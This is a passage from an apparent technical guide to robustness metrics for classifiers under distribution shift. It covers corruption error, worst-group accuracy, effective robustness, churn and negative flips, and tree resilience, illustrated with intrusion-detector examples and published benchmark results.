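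This version works for any class mix.

Low retention can also mean that the new condition is harder for any classifier. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give an example in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as new hospitals, new cameras and later years. One dataset tests a program that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and dense wheat is harder to count, so accuracy would be lower there even for a program trained in that region. Where the data allowed, Koh and colleagues trained one model without examples from the new condition and another on a mixture that included them, then tested both on the new condition. The wheat program scored 49.6% when trained without images from the test countries and 63.3% when trained with some. Both versions were tested on the same images, so the difference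 of 13.7 points comes from unfamiliar data. A company that moves its intrusion detector to a new site could make the same comparison with a few labelled days of the site's traffic. The comparison requires labelled data from the new condition, and Koh and colleagues had too little to make it for every dataset.

### Corruption error

The corruption error compares a classifier with a baseline classifier under the same conditions, whereas retention compares it with itself. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the corruption error in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, together with ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains that the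 classifier's error rates are divided by the baseline's before averaging because the hardest corruptions would otherwise dominate the average.

Let *E*ₛ be the classifier's error rate at severity *s* of one corruption and *E*₀ its error rate on clean images, and let *B*ₛ and *B*₀ be the same rates for the baseline. Then

corruption error = Σ*E*ₛ / Σ*B*ₛ

relative corruption error = Σ(*E*ₛ − *E*₀) / Σ(*B*ₛ − *B*₀),

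with sums over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE are the averages over all the corruptions, and lower is better. The 2019 paper prints the second formula without the inner brackets, which leaves it unclear how often to subtract the clean error. *DFM-X* (2023) writes them out and subtracts it at every severity.

The same calculation applies to the three detectors if B is the baseline, condition 1 replaces the clean images, and each other condition is treated as a corruption with a single severity.

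| Detector | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 10.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2.15 | 0 |

The mCE is a reweighted average error rate, so it ranks the detectors in the same order as the mean. The relative mCE counts only losses in accuracy, and C again scores best. A's relative mCE of 10.6 is also sensitive to small changes in B's losses. In condition 5, A loses 31 points of accuracy and B loses one, which gives a ratio of 31. If B had lost two points, the ratio would have been 15.5.

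Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a 2012 network, as their baseline. These networks are all old, but the results show what the two scores measure.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rate rose slightly more when the corruption was added. "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" concluded that robustness "in itself has barely changed" between the two and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement. That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. ResNet-50's loss was about 5% larger than AlexNet's, but its starting accuracy was 35% higher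 (76.1% against 56.5%), so it lost a smaller share of its accuracy and would have the better retention. This comparison is approximate because the 5% figure comes from the relative mCE, which averages 15 separate ratios. Effective robustness, a later measure, avoids the choice between points and shares by comparing classifiers that have similar accuracy on unshifted data.

DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer, on average, on corrupted ones. Such averages hide large differences between types of corruption. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changed, but 89% as many under a blur that imitates frosted glass.

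Any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". But the choice can reverse a ranking, because each baseline weights the corruptions differently. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 10% and 40% under two corruptions and another has 20% and 28%. With a baseline that is always wrong, their mCEs are 0.25 and 0.24, so the second ranks higher. With a baseline whose error rates are 20% and 80%, their mCEs are 0.50 and 0.68, so the first ranks higher. mCEs computed with different baselines are therefore not comparable.

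### The worst condition

Worst-condition accuracy measures how accurate a classifier is rather than how much its accuracy varies, so C can't rank first just by being steady. The score suits cases where a single failure does serious damage, or where an attacker can choose the condition. However, it uses only each classifier's lowest accuracy and ignores the rest of the table. A beats B by at least 11 points in four of the five conditions but ranks below B because of the fifth.

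If the fifth condition had contained only 50 flows, the 95% interval for A's accuracy there would run from 0.50 to 0.76, or from C's level to B's. Sampling noise also biases the minimum downwards. For a detector with a constant true accuracy of 0.77 and 200 flows per condition, the expected minimum measured accuracy is about 0.735 with five conditions and 0.715 with 20.

The choice of conditions matters just as much. If the tester had stopped after condition 4, A's worst accuracy would have been 0.88 and A would have won on this score too. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), an image benchmark, notes that adding groups can only lower the minimum, and that the effect is worst when the groups are small. Worst-condition scores are therefore not comparable between products tested under different numbers of conditions. The paper proposes using the three worst groups instead of one. Averaging the three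 lowest accuracies in the example gives 0.81 for A and 0.77 for B, so the order changes again.

New variation inside a familiar condition can have the same effect as a new condition. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on altered backgrounds, by changing the mix of species within the smallest group. One training method, PDE, had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but that accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change.

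### Worst-group reporting in WILDS and later work

The main metric for several WILDS datasets is worst-case performance. Koh and colleagues reported the following results for standard models, with the standard deviation between training runs in brackets.

| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy | Worst-case measure | Worst-case result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | 92.2% (0.1) | Lowest accuracy for any demographic group and class | 56.0% (3.6) |
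| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | 71.9% (0.1) | 10th percentile of accuracy per user | 53.8% (0.8) |

Of the ten, the toxic-comment filter is most like a screen on user requests. Its test set is grouped by eight identities that comments mention, such as Muslim, female or Black, and its score is the lowest true-positive or true-negative rate across these groups. Splitting each group by class addresses the constant-classifier objection, because a filter that never flagged a comment would miss every toxic one and score zero. In the three-detector example, the same split would lower C's worst result from 0.50 to 0, its recall on attacks.

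The worst-group result of 56.0% varied far more between training runs than the average did, so one run is not enough to support a worst-group claim. For the Amazon reviews, the developers used a percentile because, with so many users, the single worst user's result would depend mostly on chance. A company with hundreds of client sites could report the 10th percentile of per-site recall for the same reason.

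Group DRO, which trains directly for the worst group, raised the CivilComments figure to 70.0%, still 22 points below the standard model's average. It did not help on the Amazon data (53.3% against the standard model's 53.8%). The Amazon test users were all new, whereas the demographic groups in CivilComments had appeared in training.

Later studies still report the average and the minimum together. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation of both over three seeds. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, one version of its method reached 91.19% on average and 84.07% for the worst group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) splits the test data into four groups for each attribute, one for each combination of the attribute's two values and the two classes. It reports the accuracy of the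 worst group beside the equally weighted mean of the four. When a dataset has several attributes, it averages the minimums across them, so the reported "worst-group accuracy" can be well above the accuracy of the worst single group. For example, if the worst groups for two attributes scored 40% and 80%, the reported figure would be 60%.

All of these scores require group labels. *ProME* (2026) is a method for training without group labels, but it still needs them for validation and testing. For an intrusion detector, it is easy to record the month and site but not the attack type, which is often the most important grouping.

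### Searching for the worst inputs

Without group labels, a tester can still search the test data for cases where the classifier performs poorly. *Resilience*, a documentation page for the Python model-testing toolbox PiML, describes four ways to do this. Each method selects a difficult part of the test set and measures performance on it. "Resilience" here does not refer to recovery after a disturbance.

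- **Worst sample** ranks inputs by the size of the model's own error and keeps the worst 10%, 20% and so on.
- **Hard sample** trains a separate model, marks the 30% of test inputs on which that model does worst, and trains a second one to predict which inputs are hard. Every classifier under test then faces the same hard inputs.
- **Outer sample** keeps the inputs whose features are furthest from the training average.
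- **Worst cluster** groups similar inputs automatically and reports the group with the lowest performance.

The first method is the default, but it is circular for accuracy. If a classifier assigns each input to the more probable class, its mistakes are exactly the inputs with the largest errors, so they rank first. When a share *e* of the test set is wrong, accuracy on the worst share *α* is zero for *α* up to *e*, and 1 − *e*/*α* beyond it. With the five conditions pooled, A is wrong on 14% of flows and B on 23%, so accuracy on the worst 30% is 0.53 for A and 0.23 for B. The whole curve follows from overall accuracy and contains no information about A's collapse in condition 5. According to the documentation, performance tends to decrease as the share grows, but accuracy rises under this formula.

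The worst samples are still useful for diagnosis. In the toolbox's demonstration on credit data, one feature, Pay_1, differed far more than the others between the worst inputs and the rest, so the developer knows to investigate it. The hard-sample method is fairer for comparing products because it tests each one on the same inputs, although which inputs count as hard depends on the weaknesses of the model used to select them. Distance from the training average was a poor predictor of difficulty in the credit demonstration, where performance fluctuated as the share of outer samples changed.

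### Scoring quality and degradation separately

A weak classifier scores well on any measure of lost performance because its performance has little room to fall. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* and give each model two scores. They study trajectory prediction, in which a program forecasts where road users will move. The outputs are positions instead of classes, but the scoring problem is the same.

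Researchers divided about 45,000 recorded driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into training and test data in three ways. The first reserved for testing the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, the second those with the greatest safety relevance, and the third those with unusual road layouts. The researchers trained four established predictors on each division, along with Naive, a deliberately simple predictor that receives no map and no information about other vehicles.

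Both scores divide a reference's error by the predictor's error, so a value above 1 means the predictor did better than the reference. The quality score uses Naive as the reference, and the stability score uses the same predictor trained and tested on a random division with no shift. Each score is the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and unfamiliar scenes, averaged over five error measures. Averaging the published scores over the three shifts gives these results.

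| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Naive, the weakest predictor, ranks first for stability when stability is measured by the percentage increase in error. In the scenes with many irrelevant road users, its error in the final predicted position rose by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres, while Wayformer's rose by 21%, from 2.4 to 2.9 metres. Wayformer's error nevertheless rose by fewer metres and was still far smaller after the shift. Similarly, AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45% in the safety-relevant scenes, more than any other predictor's, but at 3.2% it was still the lowest.

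Naive's lead in stability comes from one shift, in which the unusual roads were mostly straight. Its position errors went down on that shift, so the held-back scenes were probably easier for a program that can't see the map. This is the problem of unequal difficulty that the WILDS developers described. On each of the other two shifts, Naive scored 0.954, below MTR. Each predictor was also trained only once per division, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

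The geometric mean also reduces the effect of a shift on the score. A predictor with ratios of 1.25 on familiar scenes and 0.80 on unfamiliar ones would have a stability of 1, as if nothing had changed. To measure losses under shift, a tester needs to look at the ratio for unfamiliar scenes separately.

Navarro and colleagues regard the choice of reference as an open problem. A simple reference, such as a program that assumes constant speed, is easy to interpret but so weak that every serious predictor looks good in comparison. A stronger learned reference separates the predictors better, but its own errors are harder to explain. For an intrusion detector, C is the simple reference. If we use C and replace familiar scenes with condition 1 and unfamiliar scenes with each detector's worst condition, quality is 3.7 for A and 2.2 for B. An operator might still prefer B if its traffic is in condition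 5 often enough.

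## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

A classifier that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate on shifted data too. A new classifier that beats its predecessor after a shift may therefore just be more accurate in general, with no special ability to cope with change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two models, here called P and Q.

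| Model | Unshifted accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

Q loses almost three times as much accuracy as P but still ends with slightly higher accuracy. Q's higher starting accuracy partly explains this lead and may also partly explain its larger drop. To separate robustness from accuracy, a tester needs to know how much accuracy an ordinary model that starts at 0.80 or 0.90 would lose.

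### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness is a model's shifted accuracy minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same unshifted accuracy reach. The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect ordinary models, trained on the same data for the same task without any special technique for robustness.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on an unshifted test set and on a shifted one.
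3. Convert every accuracy *x* to logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) and plot the shifted values against the unshifted ones.
4. Fit a straight line through the points.
5. Use the line to predict the shifted accuracy of the model under test, and subtract the prediction from the accuracy it actually reached.

If the line has slope *w* and intercept *b*, and expit is the inverse of the logit, then

baseline β(*x*) = expit(*w* × logit(*x*) + *b*)

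effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(unshifted accuracy).

Accuracy can't exceed 1, so good models bunch together at the top of an ordinary plot. The logit scale spreads them out, making the step from 0.98 to 0.99 almost as long as the step from 0.80 to 0.90.

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 0.65 and an intercept of −0.10. For P, logit(0.80) is 1.39, so the predicted logit is 0.65 × 1.39 − 0.10 = 0.80, which converts to an accuracy of 0.69. The predicted accuracy for Q is 0.79. Effective robustness is therefore 0.75 − 0.69 = +0.06 for P and 0.76 − 0.79 = −0.03 for Q.

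Ordinary models also scatter around the line, so a positive result may be only weak evidence of robustness. If they scatter with a standard deviation of 3 points and the tester fitted the line to eight models, another ordinary model near the middle of their range would fall within about 8 points of the baseline 95% of the time. With 100 models, the margin would still be about 6 points, so P's result would not clearly distinguish it from an ordinary model.

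A technique can raise effective robustness while lowering a model's shifted accuracy, if it lowers the unshifted accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of a model with the technique minus that of the same model without it. If P were a hardened version of Q, its relative robustness would be 0.75 − 0.76 = −0.01, and the hardening would not be useful, because a useful technique has to score above zero on both measures.

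Real techniques have failed this test. Taori and colleagues scored models on their worst prediction among neighbouring frames of a video. Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on average than the original models.

Bansal and Grover (2023) report an extreme case in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*. They trained classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using only pictures from an image generator. Effective robustness averaged +35.6 points over four shifted test sets, although accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only about 30%. On one of the four sets, effective robustness was +49.9 points. If the baseline prediction were zero or more, accuracy on that set would have to be at least 49.9%, but the paper describes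 these classifiers' accuracy on the shifted sets as poor. The baseline was a linear function fitted to much more accurate classifiers, so at 30% it probably predicted an accuracy below zero. Training on a mixture of real and generated images gave a smaller gain of 8.6 points, without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The logit prevents negative predictions, but it doesn't make the line reliable near chance accuracy. Suppose the line above also described the three detectors from the previous section as they moved from condition 1 to condition 5. B would score +0.10 and A −0.22. C, which never raises an alarm, would score +0.02, because the line predicts that a detector at 0.50 will fall to 0.48. C would rank above A, even though A is right on 64% of flows.

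### Findings from ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a robustness technique, and 30 trained on much more data. The ordinary models supplied the baseline, a fit that predicts accuracy under changed conditions from accuracy on the original ImageNet test set. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, which reproduces the original test set with new photographs, and good on ObjectNet, which contains objects in varied scenes.

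Most of the techniques gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified photographs from a different source. Robustness to artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, was only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). Extra training data helped most, but not reliably. In the best case it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but a different model, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

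These models date from 2020 or earlier, so the results don't describe current image classifiers. The weak link between robustness to artificial shifts and robustness to natural ones is still a reason for caution about traffic tests, because a detector that performs well under simulated packet loss may have no advantage at a new site.

### Accuracy on the line

The baseline makes sense only if unshifted accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. They transformed accuracy with the probit, which closely resembles the logit. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line explains.

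| Unshifted data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A second collection made in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
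| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, models with different settings, training times or amounts of training data all stayed on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under changed conditions. Pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different line, as it did for the wildlife models when compared with those trained from scratch.

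A line fit the results poorly for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the shifted data come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on unshifted data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the shifted data. Residuals from a baseline fitted to such points would mostly reflect the poor fit.

A simple model explains both the lines and some of the exceptions. Suppose two equally common classes form round, normally distributed clouds of points centred at **μ** and −**μ**, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights form a vector **θ** of length 1 has accuracy Φ(**θ**·**μ**/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift then moves the centre **μ** to *a***μ** + *t***Δ**, where **Δ** is a direction of length 1, moves the opposite centre to match, and multiplies σ by *g*. Substituting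 the new values gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (*a*/*g*) × Φ⁻¹(unshifted accuracy) + *t*(**θ**·**Δ**)/(*g*σ).

The first term is a straight line with slope *a*/*g*. With many features, a random direction **Δ** is almost perpendicular to **θ**, so the second term is close to zero and every classifier falls close to the line.

An attacker chooses the direction of the shift deliberately. With *a* = 0.7, *t* = 0.5 and *g* = σ = 1, a random shift lowers a detector's accuracy from 0.90 to about 0.82, but an attacker who knows the weights can set **Δ** = −**θ** and lower it to 0.65. A second detector that also started at 0.90, with weights perpendicular to the first detector's, would still score about 0.82 under the same attack. A baseline that uses only unshifted accuracy therefore can't predict both results. Miller and colleagues likewise conclude that the relationship between unshifted and shifted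 accuracy can be highly non-linear when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

The line can even slope downwards, meaning that the models that are most accurate before a shift are the least accurate after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause this. Labelling errors in recorded traffic could be one source of such noise.

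### Benchmarks that hide reliance on unstable cues

Two papers from 2025 dispute the idea that a strong upward line means developers only need to improve ordinary accuracy. Both concern spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the class in the training data but not elsewhere.

Suppose all the attacks in a training set came from one machine whose packets carry an unusual header value. A detector that relies on this value classifies 95% of flows correctly in the unshifted test, while one that relies on how attacks behave classifies 85% correctly everywhere. At a new site where relying on the header value is correct for 90% of flows, the first detector is still more accurate, so a line plotting accuracy at the new site against unshifted accuracy slopes upwards. At a site where relying on it is correct for only 40% of flows, the line slopes downwards. Testing only at the milder site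 would not reveal this problem.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks are of this kind. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious cues and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line. The baseline for effective robustness is therefore most dependable on the benchmarks least likely to reveal reliance on spurious cues.

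Pooling can also hide the failure. Suppose detector A has an unshifted accuracy of 0.80 and detector B has 0.90. On three quarters of the shifted traffic, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.68. On the remaining quarter, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.90. The pooled accuracies are 0.675 for A and 0.735 for B, so B still looks better after the shift, although it is worse on most of the traffic.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such subsets in real benchmarks using OODSelect, a method that looks for the shifted examples on which the correlation between unshifted and shifted accuracy is lowest. In a chest X-ray dataset, the correlation was +0.86 over all the shifted images but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions,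 including some affecting the lining of the lungs. In a set of toxic comments, the correlation was clearly negative on a subset containing about half of the shifted examples.

A search designed to find negative correlations will find some by chance, so the researchers checked each subset on models they had not used to select it. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples showed a weak positive correlation, which suggests that the selected examples are not merely difficult. The effect also varies between datasets. In PACS, which tests object recognition across artistic styles, the largest subset the search found contained only 6% of the shifted examples.

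### Models with different training data

Effective robustness also depends on which test set counts as unshifted. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set for both. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the unshifted test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was drawn from YFCC.

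A mismatched test lowers a model's supposedly unshifted accuracy, which lowers the accuracy the baseline predicts under shift and raises the residual. If P's developers trained it on office traffic and the tester used university traffic as the unshifted test, P's 0.80 would already include the effect of one shift. P might score 0.90 on office traffic, and if the same baseline applied, its effective robustness would fall from +0.06 to −0.04.

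The proposed correction uses one test set for each kind of training data and fits a plane instead of a line:

β(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w*₁ × logit(*x*) + *w*₂ × logit(*y*) + *b*),

where *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two unshifted test sets. Shi and colleagues fitted each plane to more than 100 models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted test sets. LAION is another collection of captioned images.

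| Training data | One unshifted test set | Two unshifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | +2.6 points | +0.8 points |
| LAION | +6.0 points | 0.0 points |

Adding a second variable always improves the fit somewhat, but the improvement here was far too large to be explained by that alone. For the comparison with LAION on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of objects, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98. The plane also worked for models that weren't used to fit it. The average advantage of one group of downloaded LAION models fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Most of these models' advantage is therefore explained by their accuracy on the kind of data they learned from. The correction doesn't change their accuracy on shifted images.

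The method requires the tester to know what every model's training data contained, and Shi and colleagues note that this rules out models with private training data. A company comparing commercial intrusion detectors would often have the same problem.

### When the method suits traffic classifiers

A traffic baseline needs labelled flows from every condition and dozens of detectors trained on the same data, with thresholds set by the same rule. The tester should also replace plain accuracy with the mean of recall and the true-negative rate, or a change in the base rate will move every point on the plot. Each line describes only one pair of datasets, so measuring eleven later months against the first takes eleven lines. An operator who has bought one detector has only one point on each plot, which is not enough to fit a line.

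An operator who trains detectors in-house can produce more points. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) fitted its image baselines to about ten pretrained networks, each trained further on several amounts of data. Five types of detector, each trained on six amounts of last year's traffic, would give 30 points. The operator would then have to check that the points lie close to a line in each condition. Estimating the correlation precisely can take many more points. On Camelyon17, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues needed 610 models before adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%.

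Attack traffic is a particular problem, both because attackers choose the shift and because security teams may build a test set from attacks that their current detector missed. ImageNet-A is a similar collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in its plot instead of a straight line. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A straight baseline through all of these models would mostly measure whether each one was better or worse than ResNet-50.

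Effective robustness is therefore most useful to researchers and vendors who test many detectors on the same recorded traffic and want to know whether a training technique adds anything beyond accuracy. An operator choosing between two products mainly needs to know which one performs better on the traffic it will face, and can compare their accuracies after the shift without testing other models or fitting a baseline. That operator should choose Q over P despite Q's negative effective robustness, because Q is one point more accurate after the shift and ten points more accurate if the traffic returns to normal.

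## Consistency of individual predictions

When an operator replaces detector P with the more accurate Q, Q may still misclassify some flows that P classified correctly. As the ten-flow example showed, accuracy alone doesn't reveal such changes, so the tester has to compare the two detectors' predictions on each input.

### Flips under small changes to the input

The flip rate under a small change is the share of inputs whose predicted class differs before and after it. An early benchmark for this was ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 together with ImageNet-C. It turns each photograph into a sequence of frames, each slightly different from the last, for example because the picture tilts or brightens by a small step. For *m* sequences of *n* frames,

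flip probability = number of changes between neighbouring frames / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

Hendrycks and Dietterich then divided this by AlexNet's flip probability and called the ratio the flip rate. Here the term means the plain share.

Frames with random noise have no natural order, so the benchmark compares each one with the first frame rather than with the previous one. This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one classifier changes its prediction once in a sequence of 31 frames, at frame 16, and another switches back and forth between two predictions at every frame. Comparing consecutive frames gives 1 change for the first classifier and 30 for the second, while comparing each frame with the first gives 16 differences and 15.

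| Comparison | Changes once | Switches every frame |
|---|---|---|
| With the previous frame | 3% | 100% |
| With the first frame | 53% | 50% |

The flip rate measures how often predictions change, either between successive versions of an input or between the original input and a changed version. An analyst troubled by alarms that switch on and off needs the first comparison. For both comparisons, the tester should report the size of the change to the input, because larger changes push more inputs across the threshold. The tester should also report accuracy, because a detector that never raises an alarm has a flip rate of zero.

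### Churn and negative flips between versions

Churn is the share of inputs to which two versions of a classifier assign different classes. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the error rates of the old and new versions, and *b* the share of inputs that both get wrong. With two classes, the versions disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

churn = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*.

Two versions that are each 90% accurate can therefore have very different churn.

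| Overlap of errors | *b* | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Both make the same errors | 10% | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 1% | 18% |
| No errors in common | 0% | 20% |

With more than two classes, the versions can also disagree when both are wrong. The maximum is still 20%, because at least one version is wrong wherever they disagree.

Churn includes corrections as well as new mistakes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) focus on negative flips, the inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They argue that reducing inconsistencies between versions can matter as much in practice as reducing overall error.

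| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,500 | 500 |
| Old version wrong | 700 | 300 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and churn is 12%. The update corrects 700 errors and creates 500 new ones. The analysts have probably learned to work around many of the old errors, but they may have no procedure for the new ones.

*ELODI* (2022), a paper on training image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all samples, which gives 5% here. That denominator is a poor choice when attacks are rare. If 1% of flows are attacks, an update that misses every attack the old version caught adds at most one percentage point to the rate. The tester should calculate a separate rate for attacks, dividing by the number of attacks the old version caught.

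A more accurate update also tends to have fewer negative flips because it makes fewer errors. If the errors of the two versions were independent, the expected rate would be (1 − *e*₁)*e*₂ = 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%. The observed rate is 5%, so the new version's errors overlap with the old version's more than they would by chance.

Developers can train for this overlap. Yan and colleagues use focal distillation, which trains the new model to agree with the old one and gives more weight to examples that the old one got right. Minimising churn alone would also preserve the old model's errors. Ensembles, which combine several networks, reduce negative flips further, but *ELODI* notes that running several networks for each prediction takes too much computation at scale. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with updates that add new classes. Its method protects the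 margins by which the old model separated the existing classes, and it reduced negative flips on two image datasets. The method requires an extra reference model and careful tuning.

### Resilience of tree-based classifiers

Flip rates cover only the changes that the tester tried. For classifiers built from decision trees, software can instead prove that no change within stated limits alters a prediction. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, define three properties of a classifier at an input:

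- It is **stable** if its prediction stays the same under every manipulation the attacker can make.
- It is **robust** if it is stable and its prediction is correct.
- It is **resilient** if it is robust at that input and stable at every point in a surrounding neighbourhood.

The score for each property is the share of test inputs that have it. Robustness in this sense can't exceed accuracy, and resilience can't exceed robustness.

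Suppose a detector raises an alarm for every session longer than 10 minutes, and an attacker can change a session's length by up to one minute. An attack lasting 11.3 minutes cannot evade the detector, because the attacker can shorten it only to 10.3. But a similar attack lasting 10.8 minutes could evade it if shortened to 9.8. Either attack could end up in the test set by chance. With a neighbourhood of half a minute on each side, the detector is robust on the first attack but not resilient. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small tree whose robustness is 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another very close to it, while its resilience is 0.4 on both.

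Checking every point in a neighbourhood one at a time is impossible, so the verification analyses the tree itself:

1. Follow every path through the tree, recording which inputs reach each leaf unaltered and which an attacker could push there within a fixed budget.
2. Mark every region from which the attacker can reach a leaf with a different class.
3. Count a test input as resilient if the classifier is robust on it and its neighbourhood lies entirely outside the marked regions.

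For an ensemble of trees, the software repeatedly splits the marked regions and removes those where it can prove the majority vote stays the same. It may leave some stable regions marked, but it never misses an unstable one, so the result is a lower bound on resilience.

Calzavara and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, two medical and one biological, with an attacker who could alter one feature. To see how much robustness depends on the sample, they made 100 new versions of each test set by replacing every input with a random neighbour. Across the versions of the diabetes test set, the robustness of one ensemble designed to resist attacks ranged from 0.669 to 0.727, while its accuracy ranged only from 0.721 to 0.747.

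The results for single trees on breast-cancer data show why the choice of measure matters.

| Training | Tree depth | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 0.948 | 0.904 | 0.874 |
| Standard | 5 | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 |
| Hardened | 3 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.859 |
| Hardened | 5 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 |

The hardened trees have the highest robustness and the lowest resilience. This may be because hardening moved the thresholds only just out of the attacker's reach from the training examples. On the other two datasets, every hardened model had higher resilience than its standard counterpart. The loss of 0.148 in the last row is larger than the gaps of up to 0.10 mentioned in the paper's text.

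The researchers also used an exact method to count how many test inputs stayed robust at all of their 100 random neighbours. For these four trees, the result matched the resilience in the table, so the low figures don't come from an overcautious analysis. For some ensembles the two figures differed by several points, so part of the apparent loss there may be due to a loose bound.

In these experiments, resilience is equivalent to robustness against a larger change, in which every feature can first move a little and the attacker then alters one of them. A tester could get the same protection by assuming a stronger attacker, but would have to justify the extra strength. Resilience makes the allowance for small movements explicit as the size of the neighbourhood, which someone still has to choose.

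The analysis took less than a second for a single tree and about 16 minutes for 17 trees on 20 processor threads. Production detectors can contain hundreds of trees. Stopping the analysis early still gives a valid lower bound, but a looser one.

### Robustness quantification

Resilience is how far an input can move before the prediction changes. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, keep the input fixed and measure how far the model could change before the prediction does. Their method applies to generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability *p*(*c*, **f**) for each class *c* and set of features **f** and predict the class that makes it highest.

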